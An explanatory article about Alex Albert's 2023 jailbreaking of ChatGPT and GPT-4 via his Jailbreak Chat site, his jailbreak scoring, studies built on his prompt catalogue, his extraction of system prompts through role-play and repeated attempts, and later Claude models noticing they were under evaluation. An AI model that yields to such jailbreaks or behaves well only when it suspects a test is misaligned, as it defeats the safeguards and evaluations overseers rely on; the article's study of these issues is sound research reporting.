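# Alex Albert's public views on jailbreaks, model robustness and Claude's behaviour

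## Career and basic terms

Alex Albert is a product manager on the research side of Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models. He became known in early 2023, while studying computer science at the University of Washington, for writing and collecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. His main target was ChatGPT, made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He joined Anthropic in June 2023, and for much of the time since, his job has been to explain Claude to outside developers.

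Albert's public statements are worth comparing because his role changed. As a student, he published ways around the restrictions on AI models and argued that doing so was useful. He has since spoken for his employer, Anthropic, whose own models people try to jailbreak.

### From GPT-3 to Anthropic

Albert started using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022. In his first podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, from April 2023, he said that he and his friends had amused themselves by getting funny responses from the model. By the autumn he was building chat applications. After ChatGPT came out, he found Reddit forums where people traded jailbreaks, and he was soon writing new ones almost every day.

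His website, Jailbreak Chat, grew out of this in early 2023, though the exact launch date is uncertain. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) used prompts from the site dating from 11 February onwards. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used archived copies of the site that begin on 26 February.

Albert also started a weekly newsletter, The Prompt Report, that February. He told VentureBeat in March that he had wanted a place to write about his jailbreaks and events in AI, and that he had just over 2,500 subscribers after a little under a month. In *Report #5*, on 23 March, he welcomed 1,304 new subscribers from the previous week, during which he had posted a jailbreak for OpenAI's new model GPT-4 on Twitter. In *Report 8*, on 13 April, he welcomed another 2,195. Neither figure accounts for cancellations.

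The regular issues stopped soon afterwards. The last numbered report in Albert's online list of issues dates from 11 May 2023. His independent newsletter writing on jailbreaks therefore covers about eleven weeks, when GPT-4 was new and ChatGPT was less than six months old.

*Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (Albert, 2023), published on 30 June 2023, announced that Albert had joined Anthropic as a "resident prompt engineer". A prompt engineer writes and tests the instructions that people give to language models. Albert told readers that his newsletter would continue in a different and more experimental form, but his list of issues includes only one later issue, from May 2024.

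Sources give him different job titles after that. The newsletter's page calls him "Head of DevRel", short for developer relations, which means helping outside programmers use a company's products. In an interview from this period, The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*, he discussed how Anthropic approached Claude's development and gave advice to application developers. On the social network Bluesky, Albert (2025) called himself Head of Claude Relations. This may well be a new name for the same job, since in January 2025 he advertised a post in Claude Relations as an unusual kind of developer relations position. AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*, a speaker biography from a conference organiser, also lists product work, startup partnerships and developer strategy among his duties.

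The interview series Behind the Craft (2026) introduced Albert on 17 May 2026 as a research PM, or product manager, "building the next Claude model". This is the latest dated account of his role. His AI Engineer biography still lists him as leading Claude Relations, but it is undated, so the May 2026 description deserves more weight. He must have changed jobs between early 2025 and that interview. Anthropic's advertisement for product managers on its research team describes the work as owning "the ideation and deployment of new models and products". If that fits Albert's job, he has moved from explaining finished models to helping decide what the next ones should do.

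### The Jailbreak Chat website

Albert built the site because he found Reddit a poor place to keep track of jailbreaks. People posted long blocks of text in scattered threads, and finding a working prompt could mean searching for a post from two months earlier. He scraped prompts from Reddit and other forums, added his own, and let visitors copy each one, link to it and vote it up or down. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the site also helped people write new jailbreaks faster, because everyone could see which prompts were working and build on them. The name came from his original plan to divide the site into sections for different chatbots, including Claude, which he dropped when he noticed that the same prompts worked on all of them with slight changes.

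Visitors could also submit jailbreaks, which Piet and colleagues say were briefly vetted before being posted. Logged-in users could vote on the prompts and change their votes later. The page ranked prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). A typical entry was a fixed text with a blank space where a visitor could insert any question. Albert later added jailbreak scores to the entries, using a measure he had devised.

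The catalogue was small despite the attention it drew. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* selected 78 prompts from it in the spring of 2023. Piet and colleagues went through 188 archived copies from that whole year and were left with 76 distinct prompts after removing any that needed several exchanges or lacked the blank space.

They used those 76 prompts to build most of the jailbreaks in a dataset for testing detectors, programs that try to spot a jailbreak before it reaches the model. To study how a detector's performance changes as new attacks replace old ones, they used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people were using on each day of 2023. They drew ten prompts at random for each day. Half the time, on average, a prompt's chance of selection was proportional to its net votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known. Otherwise it was proportional to how fast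 its votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trend. This gave about 3,000 samples.

The method is ingenious but relies heavily on the votes. Visitors saw prompts near the top of the page first, so popular prompts could attract more votes simply because they were already popular. An upvote from March also still counted after an update to ChatGPT had made the prompt useless, unless the voter came back to change it. Piet and colleagues call this part of their data synthetic, and it is best read as a plausible reconstruction of what people tried.

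Albert released the site's code in April 2023, in the week of his ninth report. Archived copies of the site run to 27 December 2023, six months after he announced his job at Anthropic. Two accounts suggest that it closed in 2024. Piet and colleagues write that it was maintained from early 2023 to 2024. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) mention in *JailbreakBench*, a public test suite for attacks and defences, that crowd-sourced jailbreak sites have gone offline, and cite Albert's. Neither group gives a reason. Albert's June 2023 announcement discussed the newsletter's future but not the website's, and no headline in his list of issues refers to a closure. The six months of overlap count against the simple explanation that an Anthropic employee could not keep running such a site.

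Some of the prompts survive in research collections. Chao and colleagues included Jailbreak Chat in their repository alongside automatically generated attacks, and they treat it as an example of the early period when people refined jailbreaks by hand.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text comes next. The first stage of its training, on a very large body of writing, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a question about how to pick a lock, it might answer, but it might just as easily write five more questions about locks or the next line of a detective story, because all of these follow such questions somewhere in its training text.

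Further training turns the base model into a chatbot. Albert gave a simplified account of the process in his April 2023 interview and warned that he did not know OpenAI's exact steps. Developers first train the base model on examples of questions with suitable answers. People then rank several answers to the same question, and developers use these rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The stages that use human rankings are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

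A model can learn to refuse in the same way, if the examples and rankings favour declining certain requests. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview, had tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and said that it attempted whatever he asked, harmful or not. He had no inside information, but guessed that OpenAI had then added many examples of refusal and retrained the model, without being able to predict exactly which requests it would refuse. His guess fits the two kinds of error that users met, where a model answers a request it should have declined or declines a harmless one (an over-refusal).

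Albert also complained that RLHF narrows a model's answers to a few default styles, a problem he called mode collapse.

*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), the press report that introduced many readers to Albert, opens with Metz asking ChatGPT how to pick a lock. The chatbot declined, saying that lock-picking is illegal. Lock-picking is a lawful trade and hobby in many places, so this was arguably an over-refusal. Given a role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat, the original model behind ChatGPT answered the same question and explained which tools to use. The trick worked only occasionally on GPT-4. Training had produced a tendency to decline that depended on how the user framed the question.

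### Jailbreaks and neighbouring terms

Chao and colleagues put the idea of a jailbreak into symbols. Take a model LLM, a harmful goal G, and a judge that decides whether a given response serves that goal. The attacker's task is to find a prompt P for which

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

The result of the formula depends heavily on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. A judge that looked for set phrases matched the experts' verdict 56% of the time. The best judge, a large language model with a suitable prompt, matched it 90.7% of the time. Two people who use different judges can therefore report very different success rates for the same jailbreak, and this problem also applies to Albert's own measurements.

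In ordinary use, "jailbreak" is applied even more loosely. In June 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, relayed the security specialist Kate Moussouris's account of the "jailbreak" that led to an export ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. By her account, researchers had given the model code with known or planted weaknesses and asked it to review the code for security issues. This plain request differs greatly from the elaborate role-play prompts of 2023, and it is doubtful whether it should count as a jailbreak.

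A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company or developer gives a model before the user's first message. A shop might use one to limit its chatbot to questions about orders and deliveries. In 2023 OpenAI was promoting a message format that separated these instructions from the user's text, and Albert thought the aim was to make it harder for the user's text to steer the model. He thought much more work was needed, because he had found system prompts very easy to extract, even from GPT-4.

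Prompt injection is text from a user or a web page that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. OpenAI defines it more narrowly, as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slips malicious instructions into the conversation. Metz reports a milder, related case. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, added false details about himself to his own web page in white text on a white background, which software could read but a casual visitor could not. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated one of them, about a made-up friend. Riedl had planted a false fact rather than a command, but he exploited the same weakness, because the chatbot took in text from the web without separating it from reliable information.

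People did not distinguish between "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" in 2023. In his VentureBeat interview, Albert used "prompt injection" for a way of getting past GPT-4's filters. Under OpenAI's definition, that is jailbreaking, because the user writes the whole attack and no third party is involved.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Labenz did this for OpenAI before GPT-4 came out. Albert, a student, did much the same without a contract and published what he found. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seemed willing to count such work as red teaming. He shared one of Albert's posts, wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released its models, and said that the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of testers. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies could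 be warned, suspended or banned.

### Three kinds of record

Albert's tests, from the 2023 jailbreak scores to an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, record what particular models did. Their value depends on how he set them up and whether anyone else could repeat them. In his newsletter and interviews of spring 2023, he mostly argued about what jailbreaks are good for and how AI companies should behave. He had no AI company to defend then, but he was guessing about much of what went on inside OpenAI. His statements since June 2023 draw on knowledge of how Anthropic builds Claude, but for most of that time his job was to win developers over to Claude.

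## His tests of language models, from Jailbreak Chat to Claude 3

### The jailbreak score

Votes on Jailbreak Chat showed which prompts visitors liked, but little about how far each one could push a model. On 16 March 2023, Albert announced a second measure, the jailbreak score, in *Report #4*. He explained how it worked on The Cognitive Revolution the following month.

He wrote about 50 questions of rising severity. The mildest tried to get the model to say a bad word, and the most extreme concerned things like making weapons. He put every question to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, under each jailbreak in turn. He then gave the answers back to GPT-3.5 and had it decide, true or false, whether each one contained anything offensive. The score was the share of "true" verdicts:

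jailbreak score = number of offensive answers / number of questions.

Every question counts equally, so the score doesn't show how severe the harmful answers are. Two hypothetical jailbreaks could each score 30 out of 50, or 60%. One might make the model swear or tell a crude joke in 30 answers without ever helping with anything dangerous, while the other might get it to answer 30 dangerous requests in full. Only the second would worry a safety team. Publishing a separate result for each level of severity would have shown the difference.

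Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that some jailbreaks in his catalogue drew offensive answers to nearly all 50 questions, while others produced only a bad word or a bad joke. On Twitter he shared only jailbreaks that had drawn answers to the worst questions he could think of, and by April he was applying the same rule to new entries on the site.

The choice of judge is a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 was marking its own answers, so a flaw in its training could affect both the answers and the marks. If it failed to recognise a calm, technical answer to a dangerous question as harmful, it might give that answer and then mark it inoffensive. It was also marking for offensiveness, which is a poor measure of danger. The test would count villainous boasting with no information in it as a success, and might miss a polite and accurate set of dangerous instructions.

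Even random mistakes by the judge would distort the ranking, making weak jailbreaks look better than they are and strong ones look worse. If the judge caught 90% of the offensive answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, a jailbreak that succeeded on 45 questions would score about 41, and one that succeeded on 5 would score about 9.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) addressed this problem with a new set of questions and a new way of grading answers. Its grades matched human judgement more closely than those of earlier methods, especially on low-quality answers, which had inflated jailbreak success rates the most. A yes-or-no check for offensive content, such as Albert's, can inflate success rates in the same way.

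Fifty questions is also a small sample. If we treat them as a random draw from everything a user might ask, a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so small gaps between entries on the site could easily have been due to chance. The score could distinguish a jailbreak that nearly always worked from one that rarely did, which was probably enough for visitors choosing a prompt to try.

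### The GPT-4 retest

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By the time Albert wrote his newsletter the next night, he had tried every jailbreak on his site against it. Only 7 of about 70 worked well enough for him to call them high-quality. Most of the others could still produce swearing and slightly offensive jokes, but failed when he asked for something like instructions for building a weapon. Programmers did not yet have general access to GPT-4, so he could not calculate jailbreak scores for it and judged the results himself.

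Albert had expected OpenAI's own figure, an 82% reduction, to be an exaggeration, but after the retest he wrote that the company was "pretty much on the money". His retest, however, measured how many of 70 known jailbreaks still worked. OpenAI's claim, as Albert reported it more fully in April, was that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. A model could refuse almost every plain request for such content and still be vulnerable to all 70 jailbreaks.

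By then Albert had become more careful about OpenAI's figure. He pointed out that a percentage reduction across all possible jailbreaks makes no sense if their number is infinite, so OpenAI had probably measured a finite sample of user requests.

Albert also did not report how many of the 70 prompts would have met his standard on GPT-3.5, where some were already weak, so the retest's 7 out of 70 does not show a 90% fall. His list favoured the new model, because a model is likely to do best against attacks that its developer has already seen. The prompts were public and had been written for older models, and Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI looked at his site and used some of the ideas for further training.

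A few hours after sending his newsletter on 16 March, Albert posted what he called the first jailbreak for GPT-4 in ChatGPT, with an example in which the model wrote instructions for hacking a computer. The idea came from Vaibhav Kumar, who Albert believed was a master's student at Georgia Tech. Kumar had written a jailbreak for one specific request to Bing, and Albert turned it into a general one. He told VentureBeat that this took about a day and that the hard part was making it work for every kind of question. He added two more GPT-4 jailbreaks to the site on 18 March and produced another in April in under ten minutes.

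Albert said that his first GPT-4 jailbreak got past the filters every time, but he gave no count of attempts. He was also unsure why it worked. He had theorised that GPT-4, or a filter on top of it, recognised dangerous phrases. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his later jailbreaks had cast doubt on this, because some succeeded even with the dangerous phrase undisguised. His results are good evidence that GPT-4's defences had gaps, but little evidence of how those defences worked.

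### How researchers used the catalogue

Several academic groups tested prompts from Jailbreak Chat more carefully than Albert had. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* is the closest to a repeat of his retest, because all 78 of its prompts came from his site. Its researchers wrote five questions for each of eight kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited, and put all 40 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under every jailbreak. They repeated this for a total of five rounds, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. People checked the resulting 31,200 answers by hand for breaches of the rules.

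The study's results matched Albert's view that GPT-4 was better protected than GPT-3.5. The study also found that about 97% of the prompts relied on some form of pretending, such as giving the model a character to play. Its questions varied in severity, as Albert's did. One was about spreading malware for money, and another was about the best way to target young voters, which most people would not consider dangerous.

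Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks for *Do Anything Now* from a much wider range of sources: Reddit, the chat platform Discord, websites and public datasets. Jailbreak Chat supplied 79 of them, or just under 6%, all from February to May 2023. Another prompt-sharing site, FlowGPT, supplied 405. According to Shen and colleagues, Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, the month before Albert joined Anthropic, although it stayed online.

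They grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording to see which prompts were variants of each other. They then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and tested these 55 on six models. They used GPT-4 to help write 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 kinds of prohibited use, and asked each question five times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered the question rather than just describing the topic in general terms.

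| Test | Jailbreaks | Questions | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert's jailbreak score | Prompts on his site | About 50 | GPT-3.5 found the answer offensive |
| Albert's GPT-4 retest | About 70 | Varied, including weapon-making | Albert considered the jailbreak high-quality |
| *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* | 78 | 40, five times each | A person found that the answer broke OpenAI's rules |
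| Shen and colleagues | 55, from 11 families | 390, five times each | The model answered the question |

The 55 jailbreaks had the same average success rate, 68.5%, on GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. This seems to contradict both Albert and the earlier study. One reason is that Shen and colleagues included many questions that the models readily answered without a jailbreak, such as requests for legal opinions or political campaign material. With no jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions and GPT-4 answered 44%.

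But the gap does not reappear on questions about illegal activity, which both models nearly always refused when asked directly. Jailbreaks got answers to these questions 52% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4. GPT-4's early advantage against known jailbreaks apparently did not last, most likely because jailbreak writers had time to adapt. Albert's retest used prompts written before GPT-4 existed, while Shen and colleagues collected theirs until December 2023, when writers had had nine months to work on the new model. They also chose prompts from the largest families, which probably favoured effective ones because people tend to copy what works.

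Albert contributed to that adaptation. The names of the two jailbreaks he posted on 18 March, AIM and Ucar, are among the most distinctive words in one of the 11 families. Prompts from that family circulated from 11 March to 7 December 2023. The earliest appeared a week before his post, so he cannot have started the whole family, but his prompts or variants of them seem to have spread well beyond his site.

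The same study shows how quickly a test like this can go out of date. The average success rate on GPT-3.5 was still 67% in June 2023, but it fell to 10% on the version that OpenAI released in November. When Shen and colleagues attached the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as a simple sum, the model refused those too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text itself. Small changes of wording weakened this safeguard, raising the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

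Other researchers mixed Albert's prompts into larger collections. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) collected 448 jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, Reddit, Discord and GitHub, which three researchers sorted by strategy. Findings from mixed collections like this one describe the jailbreaks of 2023 in general, so they cannot show how effective Albert's own were.

### GPT-4, Claude and Snapchat's My AI

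In April 2023 Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that a jailbroken GPT-4 would give an offensive answer but seldom went into detail. He contrasted this with the long, specific answers from an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had published in its safety documentation. When he tried the same jailbreak on Claude, he was "a little shocked" by how specific some of the answers were. This is an impression, since he gave no count and showed no answers, but he had read a great many jailbroken answers.

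His interviewer, Labenz, by contrast, had found Claude harder to break than GPT-4, using much simpler prompts that asked the model to play a bad person about to do something bad. The two accounts are compatible, since Claude may have complied less often with simple prompts but given more detail when a stronger one succeeded. A single success rate would not show this difference because it counts vague and detailed answers equally.

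Albert thought that GPT-4 could have given detailed answers and that something in its training was holding it back. But his jailbreaks may have caused some of the vagueness he noticed. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that several jailbreak techniques substantially lowered GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Those questions are harmless, so the jailbreaks were making the model less capable in general. Jailbreaks could even make it harder to get harmful answers from a model with no restrictions. This would not fully explain why the same jailbreak drew specific answers from Claude, unless it impaired Claude less.

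That same week Albert tested whether GPT-4 would keep a system prompt secret. He presented the result on Twitter and in his newsletter as a leak of the system prompt from My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. He described the test rather differently to The Cognitive Revolution, apparently on the same day. He said he had taken a system prompt supposedly leaked from My AI, added 10 or 15 rules, and entered his version in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models. Then, posing as a user, he got GPT-4 to repeat the rules word for word after about three messages.

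Albert had tested a reconstruction of My AI, not the live app. Someone else had already obtained what looked like the real prompt, as Albert had mentioned in March. The experiment does not show how well Snapchat protected its product, which may have had safeguards that the playground lacked.

As a test of GPT-4, though, the reconstruction had the advantage that Albert had written the instructions himself and could compare them with the model's output. Labenz pointed out that when a chatbot in a finished product appears to reveal its instructions, an outsider cannot tell whether they are real. When readers suggested adding a rule against revealing the prompt, Albert tried it, and GPT-4 still revealed the prompt after he changed his approach a few times.

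### Claude 3 Opus and the needle in a haystack

Albert's best-known observation about a model was unrelated to jailbreaks and came a year later, when he was working at Anthropic. On 4 March 2024 Anthropic announced Claude 3, a family of three models of which Opus was the most capable. The same day Albert posted a "fun story" from the company's internal testing, which VentureBeat reprinted in full.

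The story concerned a needle-in-a-haystack test, which checks whether a model can find one sentence in a very long text. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the technical report on the new models, describes how testers placed a sentence (the needle) at different points in a collection of documents (the haystack) and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. They chose the needle and its question at random from 30 pairs. Half of the haystacks consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and the rest mixed Wikipedia articles with legal, financial and medical documents. The longest haystacks had 200,000 tokens, very roughly 150,000 English words. For each combination of length and position, the testers made 20 versions with different background documents. Opus found the needle 99.4% of the time on average, and 98.3% in the longest haystacks.

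In the example that became famous, the needle was a sentence about the best combination of pizza toppings, and the haystack was about programming, startups and finding work you love. Opus quoted the right sentence, then added that it seemed out of place and that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

Albert wrote that he had never seen a language model do this. He said Opus had recognised that the sentence "had to be an artificial test constructed by us". That overstates Opus's response, which said only that it suspected a joke or a test, without favouring either. Albert called this level of "meta-awareness" very cool and concluded that AI companies needed more realistic tests.

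Anthropic was more restrained. In its model card, it wrote that Opus made such comments "in certain instances", but did not say how often. It also warned that the contrived nature of the task could become a limitation as models improve.

The post set off a debate about whether Claude was self-aware. VentureBeat pointed out that Opus's training data could have included descriptions of needle-in-a-haystack tests, which the model then matched to the text in front of it. In Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'*, Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute said that wondering aloud whether an easy task is a test is exactly what a person would do, and therefore what a model trained to imitate human writing would do.

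Russell compared the episode to the mirror test, in which researchers put a red dot on a part of an animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. An orangutan that looks in the mirror and touches the dot on itself seems to recognise itself. But a robot could pass by copying the orangutan's movements, with no idea that the reflection was its own. Russell argued that the behaviour is convincing only if it is spontaneous. Opus had learned from an enormous amount of writing by self-aware people, so its remark could not meet that standard.

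This is a good argument against treating the remark as evidence of self-awareness. It leaves open the more practical question of whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. A model that learned this skill by imitation would still have it. The pizza sentence is also weak evidence of this skill, because anyone reading those essays would have found it odd. A better experiment would also include ordinary documents with a stray sentence, to see how often the model wrongly suspected a test.

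Albert drew much the same distinction later in 2024, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that spotting a test does not mean a model is self-aware, and that people should not jump to conclusions without more thorough evaluations. He added that Anthropic was keeping an eye on self-awareness as a separate matter. He also said he had not expected the post to attract so much attention.

Evaluation awareness did little harm to the needle-in-a-haystack test itself, because suspecting a test does not help a model find the hidden sentence. It is a much greater problem in tests of a model's conduct, where a model that detects the test might behave well only until the test ends.

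By 2025 researchers were finding evaluation awareness in tests of this kind. Early that year Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers or users, noticed that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes realised that a scenario was testing its alignment, meaning whether it would act as its developers intended. When Apollo showed the model a transcript of a real test and asked what the conversation was for, it almost always answered correctly. However, a direct question makes the task easier, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not think of it unprompted.

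In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in October that a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often recognised when it was being evaluated. The model told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

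## His 2023 arguments about jailbreaks and AI safety

### Why he wrote jailbreaks

Albert's first GPT-4 jailbreak drew more than 1.4 million views on Twitter. Most of the replies encouraged him, but a few people asked why he had done it. Albert gave three reasons a week later in *Report #5*.

Albert argued that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would discover many more new kinds of attack than ten researchers in a laboratory. He wrote that it was better to find these weaknesses now than five years later in a much stronger model. OpenAI had paid red teamers to attack its models for months before release, and they had still missed some weaknesses. He cited Greg Brockman's remark about "democratized red teaming". Brockman also said that the stakes would rise a lot over time and that models would need to withstand "great adversarial pressure".

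Albert's own success supports this argument, since he was a student with no inside access when he broke GPT-4 two days after its release. Labenz, one of OpenAI's official testers, told him on The Cognitive Revolution that the company's next red-teaming effort should be at least ten times bigger. But a thousand amateurs may find fewer new methods than Albert's figure suggests if they copy each other. Nearly all the Jailbreak Chat prompts that researchers studied relied on pretending, and many jailbreaks in circulation were variants of one another.

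Finding weaknesses early also helps only if the weaknesses last. Individual prompts often stopped working after an update, but the ideas behind them could still work. OpenAI blocked a simple role-play prompt that had worked in December 2022, and Albert found in April 2023 that a slight variation worked on GPT-4.

He also wanted to expose the choices OpenAI made when it turned a base model into a chatbot, such as its guidelines for the people who rated answers. He wrote that jailbreaks exposed the base model, "the underbelly of the beast". This is his weakest argument. A jailbreak does not undo a model's training, so the answer still comes from the finished chatbot. Comparing a refusal with a jailbroken answer may show that the developer set a limit, but not what its guidelines were. Two weeks later, in *Report 7*, Albert conceded much of this, writing that in his experience even jailbreaks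 could not recover the kind of answer the model gave before RLHF.

His remaining reason was that jailbreaks could draw the public into a debate dominated by AI enthusiasts on Twitter. He called them "flashy" and, later, the clickbait of the AI world. His first post about a GPT-4 jailbreak reached fourth place on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and another post, two days later, led to an article in Vice. But Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that many people who had seen an article about him asked him what a jailbreak was, and then what the point of it was. He had suggested to OpenAI employees that the company use jailbreaks to teach people how its models and filters worked.

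In the same interview he said he had started because it was fun, and that this was still his main reason. The three arguments may be sincere, but he made them in reply to critics, and they do not fully explain why he did the work.

### The dispute over disclosure

Some readers asked why Albert had not reported his jailbreaks privately to OpenAI before publishing them, as security researchers often do with flaws they find. Albert replied that the company already knew about many of these weaknesses, and that Vaibhav Kumar, whose idea he had developed into the GPT-4 jailbreak, had tried to contact OpenAI about it weeks earlier. He made an exception for flaws that might expose sensitive information about ChatGPT users, which he said people should always report privately.

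One objection to publishing jailbreaks is that it also helps people who want to misuse the model. A published jailbreak is usually ready to use, and Jailbreak Chat had a button for copying one. Albert told VentureBeat that OpenAI did not usually patch jailbreaks quickly, because most stopped working only after further training or a new model. Anyone could use a published prompt in the meantime.

Albert answered that the harm was small. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a determined person could find much of the information online, and that he believed "sunlight's the best disinfectant". He shared the prompts that produced the worst answers, but not the answers themselves. He also accepted that he would probably need to be more discreet as models improved, and said that GPT-5 could be "a whole different ballgame".

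This defence was reasonable for GPT-4, whose jailbroken answers Albert found vague and often wrong. It was weaker for other companies' models. He had found that the same prompts worked on several chatbots with slight changes, and that Claude gave more specific answers. Even if OpenAI knew about a weakness, its competitors might not. Labenz offered to put him in touch with people at Anthropic to share his findings.

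Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, gives weight to both sides of this dispute. Part of the score depends on how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score on this part, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero, so publication can raise a jailbreak's severity rating. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to what an attacker could already do gets the lowest overall rating, however many people know about it. Albert described GPT-4's hacking instructions as "most basic (and inaccurate)", so they would probably get this rating.

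### The case against heavy RLHF

Albert's main complaint about RLHF was that it made models dull. In *Report 7*, he wrote that ChatGPT's answers had a robotic, metallic taste even when he asked for the style of the novelist David Foster Wallace. He compared RLHF to schooling, an analogy he took from a blog post. In this analogy, children learn partly by trying things and seeing what happens, but become less creative at school, where they spend years having their answers marked right or wrong. Albert thought that developers were similarly training the creativity out of their models to make them safer.

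He called the result mode collapse and told readers that people disagreed about whether RLHF caused it. He pointed them to a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, along with a rebuttal and a reply to the rebuttal.

There is a good theoretical reason to suspect RLHF. In its standard form, developers reward the model for answers that score well and penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result gives each answer y a probability of

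p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where p₀(y) is the answer's probability before this stage, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model tells ten jokes equally often, and one of them earns one point more than the rest. With β = 1, that joke's share rises from 10% to 23%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 86%. A slight preference among raters can become a habit if the penalty is weak.

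The earlier training on sample answers could have the same effect if those answers all have the same tone. To find the cause, researchers would need to measure how varied one model's answers are after each training stage.

Albert's main example does not separate these stages. He compared a joke by an early version of GPT-4 with one by the released model, both from OpenAI's safety document, and described the early version as the model before RLHF. But Labenz believed the early version he tested had already been through RLHF. If OpenAI's example came from a similar version, the difference between the jokes may reflect the later training in refusals.

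It was also unclear how much the training had weakened GPT-4 in practice. Labenz thought the released model might be slightly worse at medical and legal questions, but he had seen no dramatic decline. Albert agreed that training had probably done little damage there and might even have helped. He expected it to have harmed stories, poetry and other creative work more. He proposed no immediate remedy, and acknowledged that too little alignment work could produce a model "completely detached from human values". He mentioned Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic was developing, as a possible alternative to RLHF.

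Albert's more political complaint was that AI companies were choosing their models' values in private. He told VentureBeat that the problem was that the public could not tell what GPT-4's values were, not that it might swear or give terrible hacking instructions. This concern does not depend on whether RLHF causes mode collapse, because a company could train a lively, varied chatbot and still keep its rules secret.

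On The Cognitive Revolution, Albert suggested that companies block requests that come close to things society has clearly made illegal, such as killing people or making illegal drugs. He saw everything else as more of a grey area, where users should have much more control. This would help people who wanted medical or legal advice, which he thought OpenAI restricted partly for fear of liability.

The rule is appealing but hard to apply. Laws differ between countries, and they often forbid an act without forbidding an explanation of it. Many requests also have both lawful and criminal uses. For example, security professionals break into computer systems with the owner's permission, using the same methods as criminals. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authority. A chatbot usually can't check either. Anthropic chose to block such requests on Claude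 Fable 5 until it had better ways to give legitimate users access, which is considerably stricter than Albert's rule.

### His view of risk in 2023

Albert thought people were exaggerating the dangers of GPT-4, but he did not dismiss the dangers of later models. In *Report 8*, he wrote that jailbreaks were a minor issue, mainly because the models themselves were limited. He called them "a harbinger" of what people would face when models were far more powerful and there was still no practical way to align them all the time. He told The Cognitive Revolution that developers would eventually have to take jailbreaks as seriously as SQL injection, a common attack on databases.

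He also expected the problem to grow as chatbots became able to use other software. A website or an outside service could then pass malicious text to the model, so developers would have to worry about every source of information it used.

He thought content filters, which use another program to check a chatbot's input or output, probably caught most bad answers, but he called them a "band-aid". They also forced companies to choose between speed and safety. Microsoft's Bing showed its answer as the model wrote it, and sometimes erased it when the filter flagged it. Google's Bard waited until the answer was complete before showing it. Albert thought search engine users would not tolerate a two-second wait every time.

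Filters have since become more important than the word "band-aid" suggests. In 2025, Willison described Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as a system that checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer immediately. This reduces the conflict between speed and safety, but it does not refute Albert's other criticism, that people might eventually find ways around any filter.

When Labenz asked about a proposed six-month pause in AI development, Albert answered with three scenarios from Anthropic's website. Existing methods are enough to align AI in the optimistic scenario, while nobody ever solves the problem in the pessimistic one. Albert favoured the intermediate scenario, in which existing methods are inadequate but people succeed after a lot of work. He thought a pause was unnecessary and that it was "way too early" for government regulation, because both could delay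 the benefits of AI.

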